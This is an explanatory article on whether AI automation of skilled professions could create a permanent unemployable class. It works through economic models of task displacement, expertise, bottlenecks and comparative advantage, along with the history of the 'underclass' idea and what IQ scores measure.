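# Would automating skilled professions leave many people unemployable? Cognitive ability, access to work and income support

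## What does it mean to say that a group of people is unemployable?

A person is unemployable when, for years and in booms as well as slumps, no employer will pay them even the lowest wage that the law allows or that people will accept. Every economy has some people in that position, many of them because of severe illness or disability. If machines can do the work of lawyers, programmers and doctors, millions of healthy adults might become unemployable too. Social scientists have used the word "underclass" for a group that stays out of regular work for the long term and has little chance of returning to it. In 2025 and 2026, people in the AI industry revived the word in the phrase "permanent underclass".

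### The "permanent underclass" of 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did much to start the recent debate. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The forecast leaves open whether the people who lose those jobs could find others.

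In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei feared that people of lower intellectual ability could form "an unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'". When earlier machines replaced particular skills, workers could learn new ones. But Amodei argued that AI is advancing through the range of human ability from the bottom up. Anthropic's models had gone from mediocre programmers to strong ones to very strong ones, and Amodei saw the same progression starting across office work. The people AI overtakes first would then share a lower intellectual ability, whatever their trade, and retraining does much less to change that.

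The idea that spread as a meme is broader. In her New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun described a theory that circulates among engineers and founders in San Francisco. It holds that people have a short time to build wealth before AI and robots replace human labour completely. After that, everyone stays in the class they are in. The rich put superintelligent machines to work for them, and the rest live on welfare. Cognitive ability plays no part in this version, so a brilliant surgeon who owns no shares would end up on welfare, as would the hospital's cleaner.

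These are different predictions and need different evidence. Amodei's underclass can exist only while some work remains that some people can do and others cannot. The meme's prediction holds only if hardly any paid human work remains. Amodei's scenario could turn into the meme's, since, as Sun noted, his low-ability group would grow as AI surpassed more people's abilities.

Most economists and AI experts do not expect the meme's scenario, Sun added, though people in the industry sounded gloomier in private than on the record. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Sun, reported that almost every AI researcher Sun asked had no advice for a normal 17-year-old and doubted that many jobs would remain. These researchers know a lot about where AI is going but have no special knowledge of how labour markets respond, which is at least half of the dispute. The Carnegie Endowment, a US policy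 institute, sorted public figures into the alarmed (Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI), the excited (the investor Marc Andreessen) and the patient (the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan). In its analysis, they disagree about when AI will do many work tasks reliably and about how strongly and quickly the economy creates new jobs.

Amodei's emphasis has shifted. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that he had invoked the Jevons paradox on stage with the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. This is the idea that when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that its producers need more workers. The shift was smaller than Fortune suggested when it treated this as a very different framework, because Amodei's January essay already sets out the same reasoning, with farmers as the example, and says he "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following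 the pattern.

By December the phrase had appeared in Chinese business media, where 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A terrifying concept is circulating in Silicon Valley"), asked why anyone assumes the elite will escape. AI also erodes the information advantages, gatekeeping and large organisations that professionals and managers rely on for their incomes.

### Where the word came from

The fear is older than the word. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, pointed out that a labourer with a pick and shovel cannot live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener thought that computers would do to the brain, at least in its simpler decisions, what the steam shovel had done to the arm. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive. But "the average human being of mediocre attainments or less has nothing to sell", runs the passage in Radical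 Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. Ten years later the British sociologist Michael Young wrote a satire about a society that ranks everyone by intelligence. In the plot summary at LittleSis' *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, machines have replaced unskilled men, a third of all adults are unemployable, and these people become servants. (Servants have jobs, of course. Young's unemployables had lost their place in one kind of economy and found a humbler one in another.)

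The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into English in *Challenge to Affluence* (1963), from a Swedish term meaning lower class. He used it for Americans who were "unemployed and, gradually, unemployable". *READING*, a newsletter post on the book by the economist Brad DeLong (2026), explains how this happened. New machinery reduced the demand for farm labour, unskilled labour and many old crafts, while increasing the demand for educated workers. Large firms worsened the problem by hiring on the basis of credentials, tests and interviews. The educated worked overtime while the less educated stayed jobless for years, and a general economic recovery could not fix the mismatch. Myrdal did not think technology had to have this effect. In Sweden, where the state kept employment full and paid for people to retrain and move, the same machines raised wages without leaving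 a large group excluded.

Myrdal used "underclass" mainly to describe deprivation and the lack of any realistic chance of moving up. The term had little to do with how poor people behaved, as the sociologist Robert Aponte stresses. In 1964, Tom Kahn of the League for Industrial Democracy used it more narrowly, for the long-term unemployed, whose joblessness had begun to look permanent.

In March of the same year a group of activists, academics and writers, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, allowed almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and that the result was a "permanent impoverished and jobless class". As evidence it cited productivity growth above 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, and its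 own estimate that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 by its own efforts. It also quoted the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, as saying that new machines had skills equal, on average, to a high school diploma. As many as 30 per cent of students looked likely to leave school without one. The committee wanted public works and more teachers for the transition and, beyond that, an adequate income for everyone as a matter of right. Myrdal signed, but noted that his "broad agreement" was not complete.

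The forecast failed, at least on its own timetable. The decade after Myrdal's book brought some of the strongest growth in modern American history, as DeLong recounts, and unemployment fell sharply, to about 3.5 per cent in 1969. The share of adults in the labour force rose a little between 1964 and 1970, because women took jobs faster than men left them, so the fall in unemployment did not come from an overall retreat from looking for work. DeLong still thinks that Myrdal identified a real long-run problem, and points to South Africa today, where a productive core pays well but employs few people and more than 30 per cent of the workforce is unemployed.

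In the 1980s, journalists and policy writers began to use "underclass" to describe a way of life. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the economist Isabel Sawhill, who in 1989 listed its hallmarks as violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness. Myrdal had attributed the underclass to the economy, whereas these later writers attributed it largely to conduct and the policies that shape conduct. Writers on AI mostly intend Myrdal's meaning, but some of their readers take them to mean the later one.

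### Four ways of being without a job

A paralegal whose firm hands her work to software is, for the first few months, between jobs, like many people even in a healthy economy. If she is still looking after six months, US statisticians class her as long-term unemployed (European ones usually wait a year). If she stops looking, she leaves the labour force, and the unemployment rate falls even though her position has not improved. People outside the labour force also include students, carers and early retirees, many of whom could find work within weeks if they wanted it. She is unemployable only if employers would keep turning her down at the lowest acceptable wage, however long she tried and however short of staff they were.

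Statistical agencies count the people in the first three conditions, but nobody counts the unemployable, so researchers have to infer their number. A long boom is a much better time to do this than a slump, when employers have many applicants and reject people they would gladly have hired a few years before.

The 1964 committee recognized part of this problem. Official figures showed 4 million Americans out of work, but the committee estimated that more than 8 million wanted jobs, because the official count left out everyone who had stopped searching. Its claim that the decision to stop looking was "largely irreversible" was weaker, since it gave reasons but no figures. Long absence from work can do lasting damage, as skills fade and employers grow wary of the gap. Finding out how often it leaves people truly unemployable would require tracking the same people over many years.

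### A person within an economy

An employer compares what a worker adds to the firm's income with what the worker costs. That cost includes the wage and the training, supervision and correction of mistakes that the worker needs. The employer and worker cannot agree on pay below the wage floor, which is the lowest pay at which a job can exist.

Suppose that a man's work in a warehouse brings in 20 dollars an hour and that the extra supervision he needs costs 6. The firm can pay him up to 14, so he is employable if the wage floor is 10 but not if it is 16. If the floor stays at 10 but a sorting robot reduces the value of his work to 15 dollars, the firm can pay him only 9, and he becomes unemployable even though he hasn't changed. A public subsidy of 2 dollars an hour would make him employable again, as would a device that halved the supervision he needs.

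Whether a person is unemployable therefore depends on the economy as well as the person. For Wiener's labourer, the wage floor was the cost of staying alive. Myrdal had studied legal wage floors in *An American Dilemma* (1944) and, in a passage that appears in New World Encyclopedia's *Gunnar Myrdal*, warned that the labour laws of the 1930s had increased "the danger of being a marginal worker". Black Americans held a large share of the sweatshop jobs that the laws aimed to improve, and had often found work only because such jobs existed. Amodei's phrase "unemployed or very-low-wage" covers both possible outcomes, since people whose work has lost most of its value are unemployed if the floor is high and working but poor if it is low. A society that calls somebody unemployable has therefore also decided which wages are too low to permit.

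The arithmetic assumes that employers know what an applicant can do. Usually they guess from certificates, test scores and gaps in a work history, so a man who could do the warehouse job well may never get the chance to show it.

### What an IQ score measures

People who do well on a test of reasoning also tend to do well on tests of vocabulary and arithmetic. Cognitive ability is the name for what such tests measure in common, and an IQ is a score that ranks people on it. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people of the same age, then scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and about 95 per cent score within two, between 70 and 130. A percentile expresses the same ranking as the percentage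 of the population that scored lower. An IQ of 85 corresponds to the 16th percentile.

| IQ below | Standard deviations under the average | Share of people | Number among 200 million adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.67 | 25% | 50 million |
| 85 | 1 | 16% | 32 million |
| 80 | 1.33 | 9% | 18 million |
| 70 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.6 million |

About 200 million Americans are of working age, so even a small change in where one draws the line can reclassify millions of people. An IQ below about 70 is one of the criteria for intellectual disability. Clinicians call the range from about 70 to 85 borderline intellectual functioning. Nearly 14 per cent of people fall in that range, and most of them have no diagnosis. The US armed forces reject applicants who score very low on their entrance test, the AFQT, and some writers treat that cut-off as a minimum for work in general.

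The table shows how many people score below a given line, but not how many of them can hold a job. Because the scale is relative, 16 per cent of people will always score below 85, even if everybody's reasoning improves. Counting low scorers therefore cannot show whether the population is keeping up with the demands of work. A single score can also be off by several points in either direction.

Schooling raises IQ scores, but the tests do not measure practical skills a person has learned, such as wiring a house or keeping accounts. People score below their ability when they take a vocabulary test in their second language, or when they are ill, depressed or not trying. An employer may care at least as much whether someone turns up on time and is patient with a frightened person in their care, and an IQ test is no guide to either.

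### The argument in three claims

The fear of a large unemployable class combines three claims, and people who find one convincing often accept the other two without examining them.

The first is that skilled work disappears faster than new work appears. This takes more than machines that can do most of the tasks in a job. A lawyer who no longer drafts contracts may spend the day with clients, and cheaper legal work may bring in customers who could never afford it before. Demand also has to grow too little to make up for the lost work, and machines have to take most of the new jobs. Amodei argues that this last condition will be met because AI increasingly matches the general range of human thinking, so it will also be good at whatever jobs come next. Two members of the 1964 committee, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, made the same prediction in a footnote, and it was wrong about the machines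 of their day. The writer in City Journal replies that human wants are infinite, so there is always another use for the labour that machines free up. That is a good answer as long as people can still satisfy some of those wants at a price that competes with the machine's.

The second claim is that the remaining work demands more cognitive ability than many people have. The 1964 version was about schooling rather than ability, and later generations met that requirement by finishing high school. Ability is harder to raise. For the claim to hold, the remaining jobs would have to be the mentally demanding ones, whereas Sun expects work to move towards care, the skilled trades, entertainment and running a business. People with low scores would also have to be unable to do any of the remaining jobs at a wage above the floor, not just somewhat less good at them, even with training, simpler procedures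 or AI tools.

The two claims also concern different people. Those who lose their work under the first are lawyers and programmers, who mostly score well above average on tests of ability. They could become the excluded class only under the meme's version, in which ability has stopped mattering. Otherwise, the harm reaches less able people indirectly. Displaced specialists take jobs that less able people would have had, those people do the same to others, and the pressure ends up on whoever employers would hire last. Amodei's account doesn't need this step because AI displaces the least able workers first, but then specialists are not the first to suffer.

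The third claim is that a guaranteed income would support these people and also keep them from returning to work. For that to happen, the payments would have to make people stop searching for jobs or let their skills lapse, and the effect would have to last. People would also have to be capable of returning to work, which puts the third claim in tension with the second. If someone cannot do any remaining job, an income does not reduce their chance of getting one. The third claim matters for people who could work again with effort or help, and the more of them there are, the less true it is that the economy has no use for the group.

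The City Journal writer accepts only this last claim, arguing that AI will not create an underclass but large-scale welfare would. The 1964 committee also thought that public support trapped people, but it blamed the conditions that the states attached to relief and wanted to replace them with an unconditional right to an income.

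## When a machine takes over part of a skilled job, what happens to the people who did it?

Machines usually take over a skilled job a few tasks at a time, so a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts still has clients to see. Economists have two main ways of working out what happens to that lawyer. They can look at how many tasks the machine takes over and how much money it saves, or at whether the remaining tasks are harder or easier than the ones it took over.

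### How many tasks the machine takes

In *Automation and New Tasks*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe an economy as a set of tasks that either people or machines carry out. Automation in this model means that a task moves from people to machines. Most research on AI and jobs now starts from this model, according to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

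Suppose that an economy has 100 tasks and that each always takes one hundredth of total spending. People do 80 of them and machines do 20. If output is worth 1 million dollars, workers earn 800,000 dollars in total and the owners of the machines earn 200,000. The workers' total is the wage bill, which measures the demand for labour. It equals output multiplied by the share of tasks that people do.

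Now machines take over another 20 tasks. People's share falls from 80 per cent to 60, so if output stayed the same, the wage bill would drop by a quarter, to 600,000 dollars. This loss is the displacement effect.

Output does not stay the same, though, because firms automate a task only when the machine is cheaper. The saving lets the economy produce more, and that raises the demand for people in the 60 tasks they still do. This gain is the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much cheaper the machines are. If they cost a tenth less than the workers did, the same money buys slightly more of 20 tasks out of 100, and total output rises by only 2 per cent. If they cost a tenth as much as the workers, the money buys ten times as much of those tasks, and output rises by 58 per cent. (The multiplier is the gain on the automated tasks raised to the power of their share of spending: 10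 to the power of 0.2 is 1.58.)

People also find new work to do. The spread of computers created a need for web designers and later for data scientists, and at first only people could do those jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this gain the reinstatement effect. If 20 new tasks for people replaced 20 old ones that machines did, people's share would return to 80 per cent.

| | Tasks people do, out of 100 | Output | Wage bill |
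|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Machines take 20 more tasks at 90% of the workers' cost | 60 | $1,021,000 | $613,000 |
| Machines take 20 more tasks at 10% of the workers' cost | 60 | $1,585,000 | $951,000 |
| Machines take 20 more tasks at 90% of the workers' cost, and people gain 20 new ones | 80 | $1,021,000 | $817,000 |

So automation can leave workers better or worse off overall. Without new tasks, workers as a whole would gain in this example only if the machines did the work for less than about a quarter of what people cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers, since they displace people without making the economy much richer. A highly productive machine harms workers less than a mediocre one that takes over the same tasks, but it is likely to take over more tasks.

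Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slower US employment growth to machines taking over workers' tasks faster than in earlier decades, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks were created more slowly and productivity grew less.

The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone who wants a job finds one, so a smaller wage bill means lower pay per worker. With a wage floor, part of that loss would take the form of unemployment instead. The model also treats workers as interchangeable, so it doesn't address who can do the tasks that remain.

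### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time following rules that a programmer could write down. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against records and computed prices. Computers took over a large part of both jobs, and someone who only counted the automated tasks would expect the two jobs to have similar futures.

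By 2018 the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks had grown from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to which tasks the computers left for people. Accounting software took over the easier parts of the clerks' work, so the clerks who remained worked mostly on problems that took training to solve. Fewer people could do that job, so those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, the hardest parts of the job, and left counting and stocking. Far more people could do those tasks, and their entry into the occupation held pay down.

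Expertise here means scarce knowledge or skill that serves a purpose somebody will pay for. The two researchers' 2026 lecture, also titled *Expertise*, compared a crossing guard, who earns about $36,000 a year, with an air traffic controller, who earns about $137,000. Both prevent collisions, but most adults could start work as a crossing guard tomorrow.

The formal model places every worker and every task on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker at 0.7 can do any task up to 0.7 and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks at many levels, and whoever holds the job must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. Every occupation includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, which nearly any adult can do and which, by assumption, machines cannot.

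In this model, workers are spread evenly along the scale, so 40 per cent of them qualify for an occupation whose hardest task sits at 0.6. As machines advance from 0.3 to 0.5, they take over more of the supporting work, each worker produces more, and pay rises. Experts benefit from automation until machines pass 0.6, when only generic tasks remain and everybody qualifies. Less expert workers then move in, and pay drops at once to the level of every other job that needs no expertise.

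In this model, machines overtake the least expert workers first, much as in Amodei's account, but no underclass forms. These workers end up in jobs made up of generic tasks, where pay rises as automation advances because greater output elsewhere makes their work more valuable. Each advance increases output but leaves someone worse off. The absence of an underclass depends on machines never taking over the generic tasks, and on generic work paying more than the wage floor.

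In practice, automation has not always started with the least skilled work, either. After 1815, factories wiped out the skilled trade of handloom weaving, as Autor and Thompson recount in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers. The factories then needed people for simple, gruelling work. Working-class living standards took five decades to begin to rise.

### The evidence from 303 occupations

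Autor and Thompson needed to measure how much expertise a task requires so they could test their account on more than two kinds of clerk. They took the US government's descriptions of what people did in each occupation in 1977 and 2018, and scored the words. A word counts as expert if it is rare and indicates a particular subject. "Elasticity" counts because it usually indicates economics, while "pernicious" is rare but could appear in a novel, a court ruling or a medical textbook. They then used software to match the 1977 tasks with the 2018 tasks by meaning, which showed what tasks each occupation had lost and gained. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data into cards and started typing it into computers.

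The measure is crude. Some highly paid executives appear to need little expertise because descriptions of managers' work use vague, everyday phrases such as "prepare plans". Still, occupations that score higher on the measure generally pay more. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher than another paid roughly 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. Between occupations whose workers had similar schooling, the gaps were about 14 and 17 per cent.

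Changes over time also fit the theory. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 per cent relative to other occupations. Losing easy tasks raised an occupation's pay, and losing hard ones lowered it. Among occupations with the same change in their number of tasks, a rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall in employment of about 5 per cent over a decade. The number of tasks mattered separately, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model implies. An occupation with 10 per cent more tasks had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more workers.

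These averages are a poor guide to any single occupation. The change in expertise alone accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth.

Something other than automation could also have changed both the tasks and the pay, so Autor and Thompson ran a stricter test. Computers mainly took over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. These made up half of all tasks in 1977 and just under a third in 2018. The researchers calculated how much the expertise required in each occupation would have risen or fallen if it had lost all its routine tasks, then compared this with actual changes in pay and employment. It predicted changes in pay well, but it predicted changes in employment only after they excluded four occupations that had shrunk dramatically: telephone operators, office machine operators,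 lathe operators and textile machine operators.

These four extreme cases are especially relevant to unemployability, although researchers often check their results by leaving such cases out. In all four, automation, almost certainly together with foreign trade, removed a huge share of the jobs. They also conflict with the assumption that every occupation keeps some tasks for people.

The accounting clerks' higher pay may not have gone to the people who were clerks in 1980. Average pay rises when the lowest-paid clerks leave, and Autor and Thompson could not confidently separate that effect from raises for the clerks who stayed. They accept that the number of clerks may also have fallen because firms needed fewer once each one could do more.

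Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey have since tested the idea on AI, using hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 6.1 per cent on average after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pay rose where AI took over the routine part of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it took over the specialised part, as with junior software engineers.

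The findings so far agree with Autor and Thompson, but the results on employment do not. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of ways to measure how much of a job AI can do, reports that only the automation of expert tasks predicted job losses, whereas Autor and Thompson would expect employment in those occupations to grow. This may be because employers can stop advertising jobs within months, but take much longer to redesign a job for less expert people and find customers for the extra output. The growth in inventory clerks, for example, took place over 38 years.

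### Bottlenecks

Suppose a legal case takes 60 hours of drafting and 40 hours of advice and negotiation. If AI does all the drafting instantly, the case still takes a lawyer 40 hours. Each lawyer can now handle two and a half times as many cases, but better drafting software can't raise that number further, because the remaining 40 hours are a bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process. Every lawyer will have a full workload if clients bring two and a half times as many cases, but if clients bring only twice as many, there will be no work for a fifth of the lawyers.

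Software development shows how strong a bottleneck can be. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft records and public GitHub activity to identify when each developer began using AI. They then compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many who appeared not to use AI at the time of adoption were using it privately.

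The study covered three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return the finished change. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180 per cent more commits (bundles of related changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions of a program).

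The figures of 180 and 30 per cent cover slightly different tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, explains that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140 per cent, still several times the increase in releases.

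Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software production as a chain of steps. Each step combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review. Above one, a large enough supply of code can largely replace review. The researchers estimated 0.25, which suggests that extra code adds little without extra review.

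With that estimate, if the amount of code grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the output of the next step grows by the factor

(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ (theta) measures how heavily the step depends on code. Suppose θ is one half. Twice as much code then raises output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent. An infinite amount of code would also raise it by 26 per cent. Each further step that still depends on people shrinks the gain again.

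Customer demand may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. This gives some reason to doubt that cheaper software will attract enough new demand to keep programmers busy. But three months is a short time for an app to gain users, and the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the demand may lie.

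A bottleneck protects the jobs of people who can do the step that limits output. Programmers who write good code but cannot judge other people's get much less protection, and firms have a reason to employ fewer of them. Demirer told Eastwood that companies should shrink their teams and move resources to the later stages, either by retraining some workers or by hiring others. The protection may also be temporary. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while autonomous agents can already submit whole changes for review. If AI becomes good at reviewing too, the bottleneck will move again, and reviewers will have as little protection as code writers have now.

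### Who can enter a profession

The same software can help a senior worker and harm a junior one. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding is a chore for a senior engineer but the expert part of a junior developer's job. When AI takes it over, the senior engineer has more time for difficult work, while employers no longer need the skill they were paying the junior developer for.

That also creates a problem that the model leaves out because it fixes each worker's expertise in advance. People become senior engineers by working as junior ones, and they learn on the simple tasks that AI now does. Automating a profession's simple tasks may raise its current members' pay while closing the route by which new members used to join. A beginner with plenty of ability could be shut out for lack of experience. New entrants would need more training and practice, which many people could complete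 if somebody gave them the chance to learn.

When AI takes over a profession's expert tasks, less qualified people can do more of its work. *The End of Work?* (2026), an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes nurses who handle more of the diagnosis and paralegals who draft complex filings. Experiments in which AI tools helped weaker workers most are consistent with this. This is the hopeful case for people with modest qualifications, although the work pays them less than it paid the old experts. The law can still keep them out, since software that makes diagnosis easier does not make a medical licence easier to get.

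One occupation can go through both changes. Inventory systems took most of the thinking out of warehouse work at companies such as Amazon, which hired huge numbers of people to do what was left. Autor and Thompson quote an undercover worker who said in 2013 that "we don't think for ourselves". Amazon now plans to use robots instead of people for more than half a million warehouse jobs in the coming decades, and the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer. That would be good for the technicians, but it would remove one of the largest sources of work for people without qualifications, who had benefited from the first change.

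### What has to stay true

Each of these models assumes that people will still do some tasks. If machines could do every task for less than people need to live on, the productivity effect would not raise demand for human work, and no bottleneck would require a person.

Autor and Thompson also assume that an occupation's tasks stay together in one job, so whoever advises the client must be able to do the rest of the lawyer's remaining work. But firms can redraw jobs. In other research by Demirer and colleagues, as *AI Exposure Scores* summarises it, AI carries out runs of neighbouring steps and firms combine the leftover steps into new jobs. An accountant might then take over the accounting clerk's few remaining hard problems, and the clerk's job would disappear instead of becoming more expert.

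Demand also matters. In Autor and Thompson's model, when the price of a product falls, customers always buy enough more of it that their total spending on it rises. That is plausible for software but less so for tax returns, since most people need exactly one a year.

The assumption that new tasks will appear has the most historical support. About 60 per cent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to research by Autor and others cited by AEI. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* explains that new work also tends to pay well because few people know how to do it at first. But those occupations developed over eighty years, and if a wave of automation lasted only five or ten, new work would have to appear much faster. The new jobs would also have to suit the people who had lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson expect valuable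 new expertise to emerge with AI, but they note that new expertise usually benefits workers other than those displaced, and that few displaced factory workers became computer programmers.

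## Could human work lose its value altogether?

Suppose machines could do every task that people now do for pay, and any task that somebody invents later. Economists call AI with this ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and in this debate they usually assume it can also control robots. The models in the previous section would no longer apply, because they all leave some tasks to people. But people might still have jobs, even if machines were better at everything.

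### What comparative advantage guarantees

A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because every hour she spent typing would be an hour away from legal work. The secretary gives up less by typing, which economists call a comparative advantage. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than the machines at every task.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The AI is a far better doctor, but using it for an appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so it does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

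The doctor's pay, however, depends on how scarce computing power is. Suppose companies build data centres until the computing power needed for one appointment would earn only $50 in the best remaining engineering work. They will then also sell AI appointments, adding more until the price of one falls to $50. A human appointment, which is a fifth as good, brings in $10. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but if the wage floor is $15, nobody can profitably hire her.

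Smith thinks a richer society would keep finding better uses for AI, so computing power would grow more valuable no matter how much of it there was. The doctor's pay might then rise as well. But comparative advantage alone ensures only that she can earn something. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no "iron law of economics" guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

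Smith also accepts that the argument depends on what limits the supply of AI. A shortage of chips protects workers, because people don't need chips to live. If the limit is energy or land, which people do need, the owners of AI can outbid them for it. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he added that it amounts to a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much energy or land.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers the case where land is the limiting factor. He treats AI as a huge addition to the workforce. Suppose that output is proportional to L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1, where L is the work of people and AI together, K is buildings and equipment, W is land, and the exponents are only illustrative. A wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If L grows tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 per cent. If buildings and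 equipment also grow tenfold, wages fall by only 21 per cent. They still fall because the amount of land stays the same, and a thousandfold increase in both L and K would halve them.

Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He expects wages to fall in the end because physics limits how far technology can improve. In an economy without AI, wages cannot stay below what people need to survive, since workers would die and the resulting shortage would push wages back up. AI workers need only hardware and electricity, so they could keep working at a wage on which a person would starve. In January 2025 Barnett guessed a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling this low within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His model shows how wages could fall this far, but the odds are his own judgement. They also cover only wages, and people could live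 well on dividends or welfare.

### The comparison with horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief thought that people's role in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased". In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he also described computers taking over white-collar jobs, "performing first simple and then increasingly complex mental tasks".

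Demand for horses in English transport grew after the railways arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 to one within three years. But railways also carried far more goods and passengers, and horses took them to and from the station. English transport employed four times as many horses in 1901 as in 1851. A later engine could do nearly everything a horse could, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 27 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

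The same essay uses a farm to show why comparative advantage didn't save horses. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre therefore means giving up 5 ton-miles of hauling if the horse does it and 10 if the tractor does. A farmer who owns both should let the horse plough, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn $3 and the horse costs $4 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. In the same way, an employer is better off without a worker whose output is worth less than the wage floor.

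Machines also make things cheaper, which lowers the cost of living. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but machines still replaced horses. The essay suggests this was because stables, vets and the farmer's time did not become cheaper. Rent could similarly keep people's living costs high if AI made food and clothing cheap but not land.

Leontief's timing was poor. US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since. But this is weak evidence about AGI, because anyone who predicted in 1850 that horses would stop being used for work would also have seemed wrong for decades.

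In *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief by arguing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. They accept that new tasks might not appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Their answer also doesn't cover AGI, which by definition could do the new tasks as soon as they appeared.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What about the horses* that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, so horses had almost nothing to specialise in. He contrasts this with AI, which might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists. Some readers replied that engines' lead over horses was uneven too, since a horse can find its own food and steer itself, but that this didn't help horses because factories could make engines so cheaply. One reader estimated that producing a human worker takes about 20 years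 and $300,000, while copying an AI takes 20 minutes. An uneven margin helps people because they can choose the work where machines have the smallest lead, but it doesn't set a lower limit on what that work pays.

Other differences between people and horses protect incomes more than jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observed in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people can own machines, vote and revolt. Alaska, for example, pays its residents a yearly dividend ($1,884 each in 2014) from a fund built on oil money. But the poorer half of the population owns almost nothing, so ownership would protect most people only if governments spread it more widely. Even then, people who could live comfortably on income from machines could still be unemployable.

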